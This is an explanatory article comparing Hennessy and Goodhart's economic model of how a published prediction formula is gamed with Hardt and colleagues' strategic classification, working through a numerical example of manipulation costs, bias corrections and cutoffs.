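# Predicting how a published score degrades when people game it: Hennessy and Goodhart's model and strategic classification compared

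## The two models and the problem they share

A scoring rule is a formula that turns facts about a person, a firm or a computer system into a number or a decision. Banks use scoring rules to price loans, and email providers use them to catch spam. The formula usually comes from past records. For example, a bank looks at which past borrowers repaid, finds that a financial ratio was correlated with repayment, and scores new borrowers on that ratio. Borrowers who know this have a reason to improve the ratio, whether or not doing so makes them more likely to repay. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024) cites Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who worries that credit scores may no longer mean what they once did because people work so hard to raise them.

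Keeping a rule secret is a poor defense against gaming. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that rules leak, that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and that regulators sometimes demand disclosure. The remaining problem is to forecast how much a rule will degrade when everyone can read it. Hardt and colleagues modeled this for yes-or-no decisions, and their title has become the name of a line of research in computer science. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, used the tools of economics to model it for numerical predictions.

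In both models, an evaluator publishes a rule for scoring agents, which may be people, firms or AI systems. The score is computed from features (economists say "covariates"), which are observed quantities that agents can change by spending money, effort or other resources.

### Goodhart's remark and Lucas's argument

In July 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the next year, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

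The regularities were relationships between measures of the money supply and national income. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each bank chose the measure whose relationship with income had so far been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. In his first-person account, posted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

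Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hardt and colleagues present a close variant of that sentence as the original. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note how far later readings have broadened Goodhart's 1975 statement. The original is a better starting point for a forecaster because it concerns a relationship between two quantities that can be estimated before and after the measure becomes a target. But no version specifies how much a score will degrade, and the original's "tend to collapse" fits a score that loses a twentieth of its accuracy about as well as one that becomes worthless.

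The American economist Robert Lucas supplied the reasoning in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that an econometric model summarises the decisions of many people, who decide as well as they can given their circumstances, including government policy. When the policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the model's coefficients. One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose producers make more only when prices rise faster than they expected. As long as average inflation holds steady, a statistician will find that higher inflation goes with higher output. But a government that then raises inflation permanently will get no extra output, because producers come to expect the higher rate.

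The constructive half of Lucas's argument matters more for scoring rules. A forecaster has some hope of working out in advance how people will respond to a policy change if the government announces a rule they understand, but not if it makes a string of unexplained decisions. Similarly, publishing a scoring rule invites gaming but also makes the gaming predictable. Both models rely on this by assuming that agents know the published rule exactly and do whatever serves them best under it.

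### Fitting a rule to clean data

Hennessy and Goodhart's evaluator has clean data, meaning the true features and outcomes of an earlier group of agents who had no reason to game the score. The evaluator fits a linear regression to these data, which predicts each agent's outcome as a constant (the intercept) plus each feature multiplied by its own coefficient (the slope). The evaluator uses ordinary least squares to find the intercept and slopes that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors.

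With many features and few records, least squares fits the accidents of the past along with the real pattern, and then predicts new cases badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. A common remedy is to charge for large coefficients. The evaluator minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × (size of the coefficients),

where λ sets how heavy the charge is. Ridge regression measures size by the sum of the squared coefficients. Lasso regression uses the sum of their absolute values, and often sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Both accept some bias in exchange for steadier estimates. They come into the story of gaming because an agent gains more from pushing a feature that carries a large coefficient. A penalty that shrinks coefficients therefore also shrinks the reward for gaming, even if the statistician who chose it had only overfitting in mind.

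A classifier is a rule that puts each agent into one of two classes, such as accept and reject, which Hardt and colleagues write as +1 and −1. They distinguish the true classifier, which puts every agent in the correct class, from the classifier that the evaluator publishes after seeing a sample of correctly labelled agents. In the simplest case, the published classifier accepts every agent whose feature is at or above a cutoff.

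An evaluator who fits either kind of rule to clean data and publishes it unchanged has published a naive rule.

### Moving first, and mutual fit

An agent who moves a feature away from its true value incurs a manipulation cost, which may be money, effort, or lost usefulness in whatever the agent had to alter. The agent's best response to a published rule is the change, possibly none, that leaves the largest gain after subtracting this cost.

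Game theorists have two standard ways to describe an evaluator who faces best responses. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice, anticipating how the other player will respond after seeing it. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. A bank that re-estimates its formula every year on the latest applicants reaches a Nash equilibrium once the estimates stop changing, and the resulting formula is a refitted rule. A bank that works out beforehand how applicants would respond to each possible formula, and picks the formula with the best result, has chosen a committed rule.

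Let L(r, s) be the average error of rule r on the data that agents produce in response to rule s. The refitted rule r* minimizes L(r, r*) over all r, because the evaluator takes the gamed data as given. The committed rule minimizes L(r, r), because the evaluator knows that changing the rule changes the data.

Gamba and Hennessy calculated both kinds of rule for a lender predicting default. When the cost of manipulation rose with the square of its size, the refitted and committed rules were numerically similar, so the distinction hardly mattered. The rules differed when borrowers could only choose whether to manipulate by a fixed amount. If the feature was weakly linked to repayment, the committed lender gave it less weight than a fit to the clean data would, which discouraged manipulation. If the link was strong, the lender did better to give the feature more weight than that fit would, so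 that every borrower manipulated by the same amount and the lender could subtract the inflation.

Although Hennessy and Goodhart's model comes from regression and strategic classification comes from game-theoretic computer science, both are Stackelberg games in which the evaluator moves first. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a "statistician" posts a prediction formula and the agents respond. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a player named Jury publishes a classifier and a player named Contestant responds.

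### Where the models part

The models differ first in what an agent gains by changing its features. Hennessy and Goodhart's agents want a higher predicted outcome, and every extra unit of a feature raises the prediction by the same amount, so an agent at the top of the range has as much reason to change its features as one at the bottom. Hardt and colleagues' agents want to be classified favorably, which requires crossing a threshold. Those already above it gain nothing by moving, and those far below it would have to change too much for the result to be worthwhile.

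The two models also differ in their costs. In the regression model, costs rise smoothly and at an increasing rate, so an agent changes a feature until the next small change would cost as much as it gains. A larger coefficient on a feature leads agents to change it more. In the classification model, going from −1 to +1 is worth exactly 2, so an agent moves only if the whole move costs less than 2. This limit determines the agent's reach, the furthest it will move a feature to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Hardt and colleagues prove their main results for costs of the form max{0, c2(new features) − c1(true features)}, which they call separable. Squared distance, the standard example in the regression model, does not have that form.

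The evaluators also have different goals. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician wants small squared errors, and looks for a formula that predicts from each agent's gamed features what the clean-data formula would have predicted from the true ones. In strategic classification, Jury wants to put the largest possible share of agents in the class that their original features deserve. If a rule overrates every agent by one point, every agent adds to the error in the regression model, but only the agents it puts in the wrong class do so in the classification model.

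Hennessy and Goodhart subtitle their paper "A Structural Perspective", meaning that their model is "explicit about preferences, technology, and information sets", a phrase they quote from the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde. They write down what agents want and what manipulation costs, and then derive the behaviour. To many economists, a structural model is one whose parameters have been estimated from data, but Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the evaluator knows the costs. Hardt and colleagues assume the same of Jury. Anyone who wants a forecast from either model has to find the cost figures elsewhere, and the forecast will be no better than those figures.

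### How the models came about

Both models descend from work on spam filtering. Much of the earlier work on learning against an opponent treated the contest as zero-sum, with the opponent trying to harm the learner as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, considered this too pessimistic, since a fraudster wants profit, which does not simply equal the email provider's loss. One alternative was a Nash equilibrium, and Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, worked out conditions under which exactly one exists. But the Nash solution is safe for the filter's designer only if the spammer behaves rationally, there is a single equilibrium, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter before writing the message. Because spammers can test a filter by sending it mail,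 Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model has the learner commit to a filter first. The sender then responds, with a penalty equal to the squared distance between the old message and the new one.

In a paper at a 2016 theoretical computer science conference, Hardt and colleagues kept that order of moves but extended the setting to people such as college applicants. There the two sides often want the same outcome, such as a good student being admitted. Hardt and colleagues also judged a classifier on the population that agents come from, whereas Brückner and Scheffer had defined their equilibrium on the training sample. They also used a different family of costs, which is why they describe the two sets of results as incomparable.

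Hennessy and Goodhart came to the problem from economics, almost half a century after Goodhart made the offhand remark now known as Goodhart's law. They cite both computer-science papers and distinguish their own work as dealing with continuous outcomes. Both approaches are still in use. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a firm that announces a classifier and agents who respond to it, while Gamba and Hennessy apply the regression approach to credit scoring.

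### A running example

One small population is enough to compare the models. Each agent has a true feature x, spread evenly from 0 to 10, and an outcome

y = 2 + 0.5x + noise,

where the noise averages zero. Expected outcomes therefore run from 2 to 7, with a mean of 4.5. An agent is qualified if x is at least 6, which is true of 40% of agents and corresponds to an expected outcome of 5 or more. Given plenty of clean data, a regression recovers the intercept of 2 and the slope of 0.5.

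Agents find it worthwhile to push the feature up by 2, and gaming never changes y. Hardt and colleagues have a good picture of this kind of gaming. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so parents who learn that an admissions office counts books can fill an attic with unread ones, and the child is no better a student. (Some efforts to raise a score do improve the true outcome, which changes what the evaluator should want.)

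The figure of 2 comes about differently in each model. For the regression model, let a push of size a cost 0.125a². The next small push then costs 0.25a per unit and earns 0.5 per unit, the slope of the formula, and the two are equal at a = 2. For the classification model, let each unit of push cost 1. Acceptance is worth 2, so an agent will cover any gap smaller than 2, and will go no further than the cutoff. Three agents show the result when the evaluator publishes the naive rule in each case:

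| True x | Expected y | Qualified? | x shown when the evaluator publishes the formula 2 + 0.5x | x shown when the evaluator publishes a cutoff of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | No | 3 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 4.25 | No | 6.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | Yes | 10 | 8 |

The evaluator sees only the last two columns. Under the formula, everyone moves by the same amount, and the displayed values run from 2 to 12. Under the cutoff, only the agent at 4.5 moves. Changing the rule also affects the push differently in the two models. If the evaluator halves the slope to 0.25, agents push by 1 instead of 2. If the evaluator moves the cutoff, the reach stays at 2, but different agents are within that distance of the cutoff.

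## Predicting the drift of a numerical score

When the evaluator in the running example publishes the formula 2 + 0.5x, every agent raises its feature by 2 and its score by 1. Hennessy and Goodhart derive this kind of forecast for any number of features and a broad family of manipulation costs, and they also derive the correction.

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the future agents differ from the agents in the clean data only in that they can game the score. In both groups, the outcome is the same linear function of the true features plus normally distributed noise, so any loss of accuracy comes from gaming. Real scores also drift because economies and populations change, but the model doesn't include those changes.

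### How far an agent pushes

An agent receives its predicted outcome minus what it spends on manipulation. If β_j is the published slope on feature j and a_j is the agent's push on that feature, the agent chooses its pushes to maximize

intercept + Σ β_j(x_j + a_j) − Σ C_j(a_j).

The costs of pushing different features simply add up, so the agent can settle each feature on its own. Hennessy and Goodhart first give each cost the form

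C(a) = (c/γ)|a|^γ, with c > 0 and γ > 1.

Here c sets how costly manipulation is, and γ sets how quickly the cost steepens as the push grows. The cost is absolute, so a push of 2 costs an agent whose true feature is 1 as much as it costs an agent whose true feature is 8.

Pushing slightly further costs c|a|^(γ−1) per unit and earns |β| per unit. The agent stops where the two are equal, which gives

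|a| = (|β|/c)^(1/(γ−1)).

The agent raises the feature if its slope is positive and lowers it if its slope is negative, as a borrower would lower outstanding debt. When γ is 2, the cost is quadratic and the agent moves the feature by |β|/c, which is 0.5/0.25 = 2 in the running example.

The formula for the push does not include the agent's true feature or the intercept. Every agent therefore pushes by the same amount, and an evaluator cannot discourage gaming by lowering the intercept to mark everyone down. Of the score's coefficients, only the slopes affect the push, and agents do not game a feature whose slope is zero.

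The formula expresses costs in points of score. If a point is worth v to an agent instead of 1, the push becomes (v|β|/c)^(1/(γ−1)), as if c were replaced by c/v. The ratio v/c measures optimization pressure, which is how strongly agents push on the score. If a lender starts using an old score to price much larger loans, v rises and gaming increases, even though c has not fallen. Doubling v doubles the push when costs are quadratic (γ = 2) and multiplies it by about 1.4 when γ = 3.

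### From the push to the bias

Each unit of push on a feature moves the prediction by that feature's slope. Multiplying the slope by the push and adding up over the features gives the Goodhart bias, the average amount by which gaming inflates the predictions of a rule fitted to clean data:

Goodhart bias = Σ |β_j| × (|β_j|/c_j)^(1/(γ−1)) = Σ c_j^(−1/(γ−1)) |β_j|^(γ/(γ−1)).

Every term in the bias is positive, because lowering a feature with a negative slope also raises the score. The terms therefore never cancel, and a formula with many modest slopes can have a large bias.

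In the running example the bias is 0.5²/0.25 = 1. Each agent spends an amount equal to the bias divided by γ, which here is 0.5, so under the naive rule it gains a point of score for half a point of cost. The forecast depends heavily on γ, as these figures for a slope of 0.5 and c = 0.25 show:

| γ | Push | Goodhart bias | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
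| 3 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Growing without limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row follows from the shape of the cost. As γ grows, |a|^γ/γ goes to zero for any push smaller than 1 and to infinity for any push larger than 1. In the limit, all agents therefore push by 1, whatever the slope and c.

Hennessy and Goodhart use these formulas to connect gaming with Ridge and Lasso regression. In an equivalent form of Ridge, the evaluator minimizes the sum of squared errors subject to a cap, Σβ_j² ≤ t, and a heavier penalty λ corresponds to a lower cap. With quadratic costs and the same c for every feature, the Goodhart bias is Σβ_j²/c. If the cap binds, Σβ_j² equals t and the bias is t/c. For example, capping the squared slope at 0.09 lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.3, which reduces the push to 1.2 and the bias to 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

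Lasso caps the sum of the absolute slopes instead. As γ grows without limit, every agent pushes each feature that has a nonzero slope by 1, so the bias is Σ|β_j|, which equals the Lasso cap.

The Ridge result holds only if c is the same for every feature in whatever units the evaluator uses. Suppose one feature has c = 0.25 and another has c = 2.5. A formula with a slope of 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second has a bias of 1. Swapping the slopes leaves the sum of squares unchanged but cuts the bias to 0.1. An evaluator who knows only the cap cannot tell which formula has the lower bias.

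Tighter caps still reduce the damage, and Hennessy and Goodhart call them a "rough method" for doing so. A formula for quadratic costs in *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) shows how rough they are. It splits the mean squared error after gaming into three parts: the fit lost by using slopes other than the best clean-data slopes, the square of the average shift that remains in the predictions, and noise that no formula can remove. In the running example, the naive rule loses no fit but has a shift of 1, so gaming adds 1 to its squared error. Capping the slope at 0.3, and raising the intercept to 3 so that the formula still fits the clean data on average, adds 0.33 in lost fit and 0.13 in squared shift, for a total of 0.46. Shrinkage alone can reduce the added error to about 0.43 at best, with a slope of 0.34, while changing the intercept removes all of it.

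### Why cross-validation misses the bias

Evaluators usually check a prediction formula by cross-validation. They split the clean data into parts, fit the formula to all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. They often choose the Ridge or Lasso penalty this way too.

Cross-validation tests the formula on agents who had no more reason to game than the agents used to fit it. In the running example, it would return roughly the noise in the outcomes whether the cost of gaming, c, was 0.25 or 25, because c does not enter the calculation. Yet the Goodhart bias is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Hennessy and Goodhart state in one version of their abstract that standard cross-validation fails to detect Goodhart bias. It also picks too loose a cap for an evaluator who intends to publish the fitted formula unchanged, because it measures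 how much a tighter cap reduces overfitting but not how much it reduces gaming.

Gaming can greatly increase a score's prediction error. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated a population with three features, one of them both highly predictive and easy to manipulate. A least-squares formula had a mean squared error of 0.27 when nobody gamed it and 3,961 once the simulated people responded to it. They chose the simulation's numbers to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the increase does not indicate what happens in a typical case. However, no amount of testing on the ungamed sample would have revealed the problem.

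Statisticians call the general problem distribution shift. The Stanford lecture slides *When validation isn't enough* describe a model that predicts air pollution from the previous day's reading, trained only on ordinary days. When a dust storm drove the air quality index to 7,835, the model predicted 30. Cross-validation could not have caught this, because it holds out points that resemble the training data. DST Group, an Australian defence research agency, gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza outbreaks accurately for several years and then suddenly got their timing and intensity wrong.

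People game a score in response to the published rule, so an evaluator who knows what manipulation costs them can calculate the resulting shift in advance.

### Absolute costs: lower the intercept

With absolute costs the calculation leads to a very simple correction. Gaming adds the same amount to every agent's prediction, so the evaluator subtracts that amount from the intercept and keeps the slopes:

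new intercept = old intercept − Σ c_j^(−1/(γ−1)) |β_j|^(γ/(γ−1)).

In the running example, the intercept falls from 2 to 1, and the evaluator publishes 1 + 0.5x. The slope is unchanged, so agents still raise their features by 2. Agents with true features of 1, 4.5 and 8 now receive scores of 2.5, 4.25 and 6, which are their expected outcomes. The correction is exact for every agent, not just on average.

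It may seem odd that agents keep paying to game a score that no longer rewards them for it. But an agent that stopped would save 0.5 in costs and lose a full point of score, since the evaluator would still subtract 1. Gamba and Hennessy compare a similar result in their credit model with Jeremy Stein's 1989 account of company managers who borrow in secret to inflate their earnings. The stock market works out how much inflation to expect and prices the shares correctly, yet the managers carry on. (Hennessy and Goodhart treat this wasted spending as a social cost and show that averaging several models can reduce it.)

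An evaluator that knew nothing about agents' costs could find the same correction from data. If it publishes 2 + 0.5x, agents push x up by 2, and refitting the regression to the displayed features and later outcomes gives 1 + 0.5x. Agents respond to this formula exactly as they did to the old one, so further refitting changes nothing. Unlike the structural calculation, this method requires scoring a whole group of agents a point too high and waiting for their outcomes before making the correction.

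One refit is enough only because everyone games equally. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, some people could game ten times as easily as others, and the error after one refit was still 626. When the evaluator kept refitting to all the data so far, the error fell to 4.4 by the third refit, but the formula took around a thousand announcements to settle near its equilibrium. When the evaluator used only the latest round of data, the formula swung between high and low weights on the easily gamed feature and never settled.

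Equal gaming also preserves the ranking of agents, because everyone's score rises by 1 under the naive rule. Someone who uses only the ranking needs no correction, but a lender who sets interest rates from the scores would underprice every loan without one. When Gamba and Hennessy let borrowers manipulate only by a fixed amount, the prediction error in their linear model rose because some borrowers manipulated and others did not. As the slope rose and most borrowers came to manipulate, the error fell over part of the range.

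### Percentage costs: lower the slopes

For some features an absolute cost is implausible. Adding a million dollars to reported sales is harder for a corner shop than for a supermarket chain. Hennessy and Goodhart therefore also consider costs that depend on the size of the push relative to the true feature, which must be positive:

C(a) = (c/γ) |a/x|^γ x.

The best push is now (|β|/c)^(1/(γ−1)) × x, so all agents change the feature by the same percentage. In the running example with quadratic costs and c = 2, each agent facing the naive slope of 0.5 inflates its feature by 0.5/2, or 25%. This adds 0.125x to its predicted outcome, which is nothing for an agent with x = 0 and 1.25 for an agent with x = 10.

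The average bias is 0.625, but subtracting this from the intercept would leave agents at the bottom scoring 0.625 too low and agents at the top 0.625 too high. The bias depends on the true features as well as the coefficients, so a cap on the coefficients no longer determines it. This is why Hennessy and Goodhart, in their abstract, call standard penalties inappropriate for percentage costs.

Because the inflation is proportional to x, the evaluator can undo it by lowering the slope. Dividing the old slope by 1.25 gives 0.4, which is close but not quite right. A lower slope gives agents less reason to game, so they would inflate by only 20%, and the effective slope would be 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 instead of 0.5. The evaluator needs a slope that is correct after agents have responded to that slope. Writing β̂ for the clean-data slope and β̃ for the published one, the condition is

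β̂ = β̃ + c^(−1/(γ−1)) |β̃|^(γ/(γ−1)).

On the right, the first term is what the published slope contributes through the true feature, and the second is what it contributes through gaming. In the example the equation is 0.5 = β̃ + β̃²/2, and its positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Agents respond by inflating the feature by 20.7%, and 0.414 × 1.207 = 0.5. The intercept stays at 2. The three agents now fare as follows:

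| True x | Expected y | x shown, naive slope | Score, naive slope | x shown, corrected slope | Score, corrected slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 1.21 | 2.5 |
| 4.5 | 4.25 | 5.63 | 4.81 | 5.43 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9.66 | 6 |

Repeated refitting would get there too. Starting from 0.5, the successive slopes are 0.4, 0.417 and 0.414.

The quadratic equation has a second solution at −1 − √2, or about −2.41. A slope of −2.41 gives agents a reason to push the feature down by 121% of its true value, so an agent at 8 displays about −1.66. Multiplying the negative slope by the negative displayed value gives 0.5x again, so the predictions are still correct. But a feature such as sales or the number of books in a household cannot go below zero. Agents would stop at zero, everyone would display the same value, and the evaluator would learn nothing from it. Even if negative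 values were possible, the agent at 8 would spend almost 12 points on manipulation, compared with about 0.34 under the slope of 0.414. The evaluator should use the positive solution, and there is always exactly one when the clean-data slope is positive.

Negative slopes are harder. With quadratic costs the solutions are

β̃ = [−c ± √(c² + 4cβ̂)]/2,

and they are real only if β̂ is at least −c/4. To see why, suppose the evaluator publishes a slope of −s on a borrower's debt. Borrowers hide a fraction s/c of the debt, so the published slope lowers the score by s(1 − s/c) per unit of true debt. A harsher slope at first lowers the score by more, but it also leads borrowers to hide more. The effect is largest at s = c/2, where borrowers hide half their debt, and it is then c/4 per unit.

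With c = 2, no published slope can reproduce a clean-data slope steeper than −0.5. For a clean-data slope of −0.5, the only solution is a published slope of −1. Between −0.5 and 0 there are two solutions. For a clean-data slope of −0.3, they are about −0.37, at which borrowers hide 18% of their debt, and −1.63, at which they hide 82%. Both give correct predictions, but the first burdens borrowers far less. Lowering the slope from −0.3 to −0.37 makes it steeper, so the evaluator has to put more weight on debt, whereas lowering a positive slope puts less weight on the feature.

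With percentage costs, gaming can also change the ranking if the score uses several features. Inflating a single feature by 25% for everyone doesn't change the order, but when there are several features, agents may inflate some more than others, and the naive rule can then rank agents incorrectly. Suppose two features each have a slope of 0.5, and agents inflate the first by 25% but cannot change the second. An agent with true values of 4 and 5 should get 4.5 points above the intercept, and an agent with 6 and 2.8 should get 4.4. After gaming, they get 5 and 5.15. Correcting each slope separately restores both the scores and the order.

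### Imputing the gaming before fitting

Lowering an intercept or solving for a slope works because the gaming follows a simple pattern. Hennessy and Goodhart also propose a general algorithm for cases where it may not:

1. Pick a candidate formula.
2. For every agent in the clean data, work out how it would have gamed that formula, and change its features accordingly.
3. Apply the candidate formula to the changed features and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, adding a penalty for large slopes if desired.
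4. Repeat for other candidates, and publish the one with the smallest total.

Changing the features in step 2 is what statisticians call imputing: the evaluator fills in data it has not observed. Four candidates show the algorithm at work on the running example, with absolute quadratic costs and c = 0.25:

| Candidate formula | Imputed push | Average prediction minus average outcome | Squared error above the noise |
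|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 0.5x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 + 0.4x | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 1.86 + 0.4x | 1.6 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 + 0.5x | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The search ends at 1 + 0.5x, the same formula that lowering the intercept gives. The imputed data differ from row to row because agents respond to the slope. An evaluator who imputed the gaming once, for the naive rule, and compared candidates on that fixed data set would ignore this response.

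Björkegren and colleagues use the same approach in work since retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). They replace the separate costs of each feature with a matrix C, so that changing one feature can make another easier or harder to change. If β is the list of slopes, the push is C⁻¹β and the bias is β′C⁻¹β, which reduces to Σβ_j²/c_j when the features do not interact. For example, if two features each have a slope of 0.5 and C⁻¹ has 4s on its diagonal, the bias is 2 when the other entries are 0. It rises to 2.5 when they are 1, because gaming one feature then makes the other easier to game.

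Imputation also corrects cross-validation. If the evaluator imputes gaming to the agents in the test data as well, the test measures the error the candidate would have after publication, at least if the cost figures are right.

The algorithm and the equilibrium in Hennessy and Goodhart's paper are not quite the same. The equilibrium requires only that the published rule reproduce the clean-data predictions for every possible agent. The algorithm instead searches over all rules for the one with the smallest error after gaming, and without a penalty it finds the committed rule.

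Often the difference does not matter. Kaur and colleagues prove that when costs are quadratic and known, a rule with the best clean-data slopes and the lowered intercept has no error beyond the noise, and no linear rule can do better. In the running example, 1 + 0.5x is therefore the equilibrium rule, the refitted rule and the committed rule.

But if the clean-data formula is poor, the equilibrium rule reproduces its faults. An evaluator who caps the slope at 0.3 gets the clean-data formula 3 + 0.3x and publishes 2.64 + 0.3x after correcting for gaming. The published rule fully offsets the gaming, but its squared error is still 0.33 above the noise. A cap that tight might make sense with few records, but not with many.

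When costs depend on percentages, adding a penalty also makes the algorithm and the equilibrium give different published slopes. The equilibrium calculation penalizes the clean-data slope and then converts it to the published slope, whereas the algorithm penalizes the published slope directly. In the example with c = 2, adding the squared slope to the average squared error gives a published slope of 0.376 in the equilibrium and 0.390 with the algorithm. With absolute costs, the two methods agree because the published slope equals the clean-data slope.

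The algorithm has a clearer advantage when no equilibrium exists. If the clean-data slope on debt is −0.6 and c is 2, no published slope gives an effective slope of −0.6 once borrowers respond. The algorithm still returns a published slope of −1, which gives an effective slope of −0.5. If debt is spread evenly from 0 to 10, this difference adds only 0.08 to the squared error.

Hennessy and Goodhart suggest that the algorithm could also handle agents who differ from one another, and they put the illustrations in an online appendix. Both cases they work out in the article give every agent the same known cost, and their corrections are complete only because of this. When agents manipulate by different amounts that the evaluator cannot observe, no single subtraction is right for all of them.

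### When the cost figure is wrong

An evaluator that lowers the intercept needs an estimate of c. If the estimate is wrong, the corrected scores are off by the true bias minus the estimated bias. Suppose the evaluator in the running example believes that c is 0.25 and subtracts 1. If c is really 0.125, agents push by 4 and the bias is 2, so the corrected scores are 1 too high, compared with 2 too high without the correction. If c is really 0.5, agents push by 1 and the bias is 0.5, so the corrected scores are 0.5 too low, which is as inaccurate as making no correction. With quadratic costs, correcting the intercept makes scores less accurate whenever c is more than twice the evaluator's estimate.

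Shrinking the slopes is a cruder remedy but a less fragile one, because agents with less to gain will game less whatever the cost of gaming turns out to be. Kaur and colleagues give an example in which the clean-data slope is 1, the feature has a variance of 1, and 1/c is between 0.5 and 2.5. Correcting the intercept using the midpoint, 1.5, leaves a squared error of up to 1 above the noise. Using Ridge to halve the slope, without changing the intercept, leaves at most 0.64. The two remedies can also be combined. By the same formula, halving the slope and then correcting the intercept for the midpoint leaves at most 0.31.

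Some evaluators cannot adjust the intercept freely. Kaur and colleagues are interested in Medicare Advantage, the American program in which the government pays private insurers according to risk scores computed from patients' diagnoses. Insurers raise the scores by reporting more diagnoses or more serious ones. The program's administrators have mostly responded by removing diagnoses that are easy to exaggerate and restricting the coefficients on others. In 2024 they removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from the formula.

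Kaur and colleagues tested this kind of response on simulated records for 5,000 patients, using 30 diagnosis variables. Keeping 25 of the variables and shrinking their coefficients with Ridge gave about 40% less error after gaming than applying Ridge to all 30. Health policy researchers had proposed dropping the groups of diagnoses that insurers exaggerate most, but the 25 variables included every diagnosis in the data from those groups. Removing the groups gave worse predictions because it also discarded information about who was ill. The simulated insurers followed the quadratic model exactly, so the result compares ways of designing a formula and is not evidence about how real insurers behave.

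Even a poor estimate of manipulation costs can be far better than none. In the three-feature simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a formula that anticipated gaming and used the correct costs had an error of 1.9. When they doubled the estimated costs and ignored the interactions between features, the error rose to 10.8. The least-squares formula, which amounts to assuming that manipulation is impossible, had an error of 3,961.

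## Predicting errors in a yes-or-no decision

When the evaluator in the running example publishes a cutoff of 6 instead of a formula, it misclassifies 20% of agents. All of them are unqualified agents with true features between 4 and 6 who raise the feature to 6. Hardt and colleagues derive such forecasts and, for separable costs, also find the rule that leaves the fewest errors.

### Who moves

In their model, h(x) is the class that an agent with true features x deserves, f is the published rule, and Δ(x) is what the agent displays in response. The evaluator's payoff is the share of agents for whom f(Δ(x)) = h(x). An agent's payoff is

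f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)),

which is +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus the cost of moving from x to Δ(x).

A rejected agent gets −1 if it stays put and 1 minus the cost if it moves to the lowest-cost accepted position, so it moves only when that cost is below 2. At a cost of exactly 2 the agent is indifferent, and Hardt and colleagues assume that it stays. No agent moves part of the way, because a partial move has a cost and still ends in rejection.

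If each unit of push costs k, the reach is 2/k, which is 2 in the running example. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for any number of features when cost is proportional to distance.

If acceptance is worth v more than rejection, instead of 2, the reach is v/k, so doubling the stakes doubles the reach. A forecaster needs only the ratio of stakes to costs, as in the regression model.

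### The naive cutoff and a higher one

The error of a naive cutoff is the share of agents whose true features lie below the cutoff but close enough to reach it by gaming, so it depends on where the evaluator puts the cutoff. If only 5% of agents had true features between 4 and 6, a cutoff of 6 would misclassify 5%, even though each of those agents gamed just as hard. By contrast, with absolute costs, the Goodhart bias of a regression formula does not depend on how the true features are distributed.

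In the running example, the naive cutoff admits everyone above 4, and a third of those admitted are unqualified. The average expected outcome among accepted agents falls from 6 to 5.5. Raising the cutoff changes who gets in:

| Published cutoff | True x of agents who get in | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | True x of agents who pay to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Above 4 | 20% | 0% | 4 to 6 |
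| 7 | Above 5 | 10% | 0% | 5 to 7 |
| 8 | Above 6 | 0% | 0% | 6 to 8 |
| 9 | Above 7 | 0% | 10% | 7 to 9 |

A cutoff of 8 eliminates the error. The evaluator gets it by adding the reach to the original cutoff, much as the regression evaluator subtracts the bias from the intercept. But qualified agents between 6 and 8, who are half of all qualified agents, now have to raise their scores to be accepted, which matters if the evaluator counts their costs as a loss. In every row, 20% of agents raise their scores, at an average cost of 1, and the cutoff only determines which agents do so.

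Testing on clean data would mislead the evaluator, as it would with a regression formula. On clean data, a cutoff of 6 appears to make no errors, and a cutoff of 8 appears to wrongly reject 20% of agents.

The correction also depends on how accurately the evaluator estimates the cost of gaming. Suppose the evaluator believes the reach is 2 and publishes a cutoff of 8. If the reach is really 4, everyone above 4 gets in and the error is 20%, compared with 40% under the naive cutoff. If the reach is really 0.5, the evaluator wrongly rejects the agents between 6 and 7.5, an error of 15%, compared with 5% under the naive cutoff. In this evenly spread population, raising the cutoff increases the error if gaming costs more than twice the evaluator's estimate. The same limit applied to lowering the intercept under quadratic costs.

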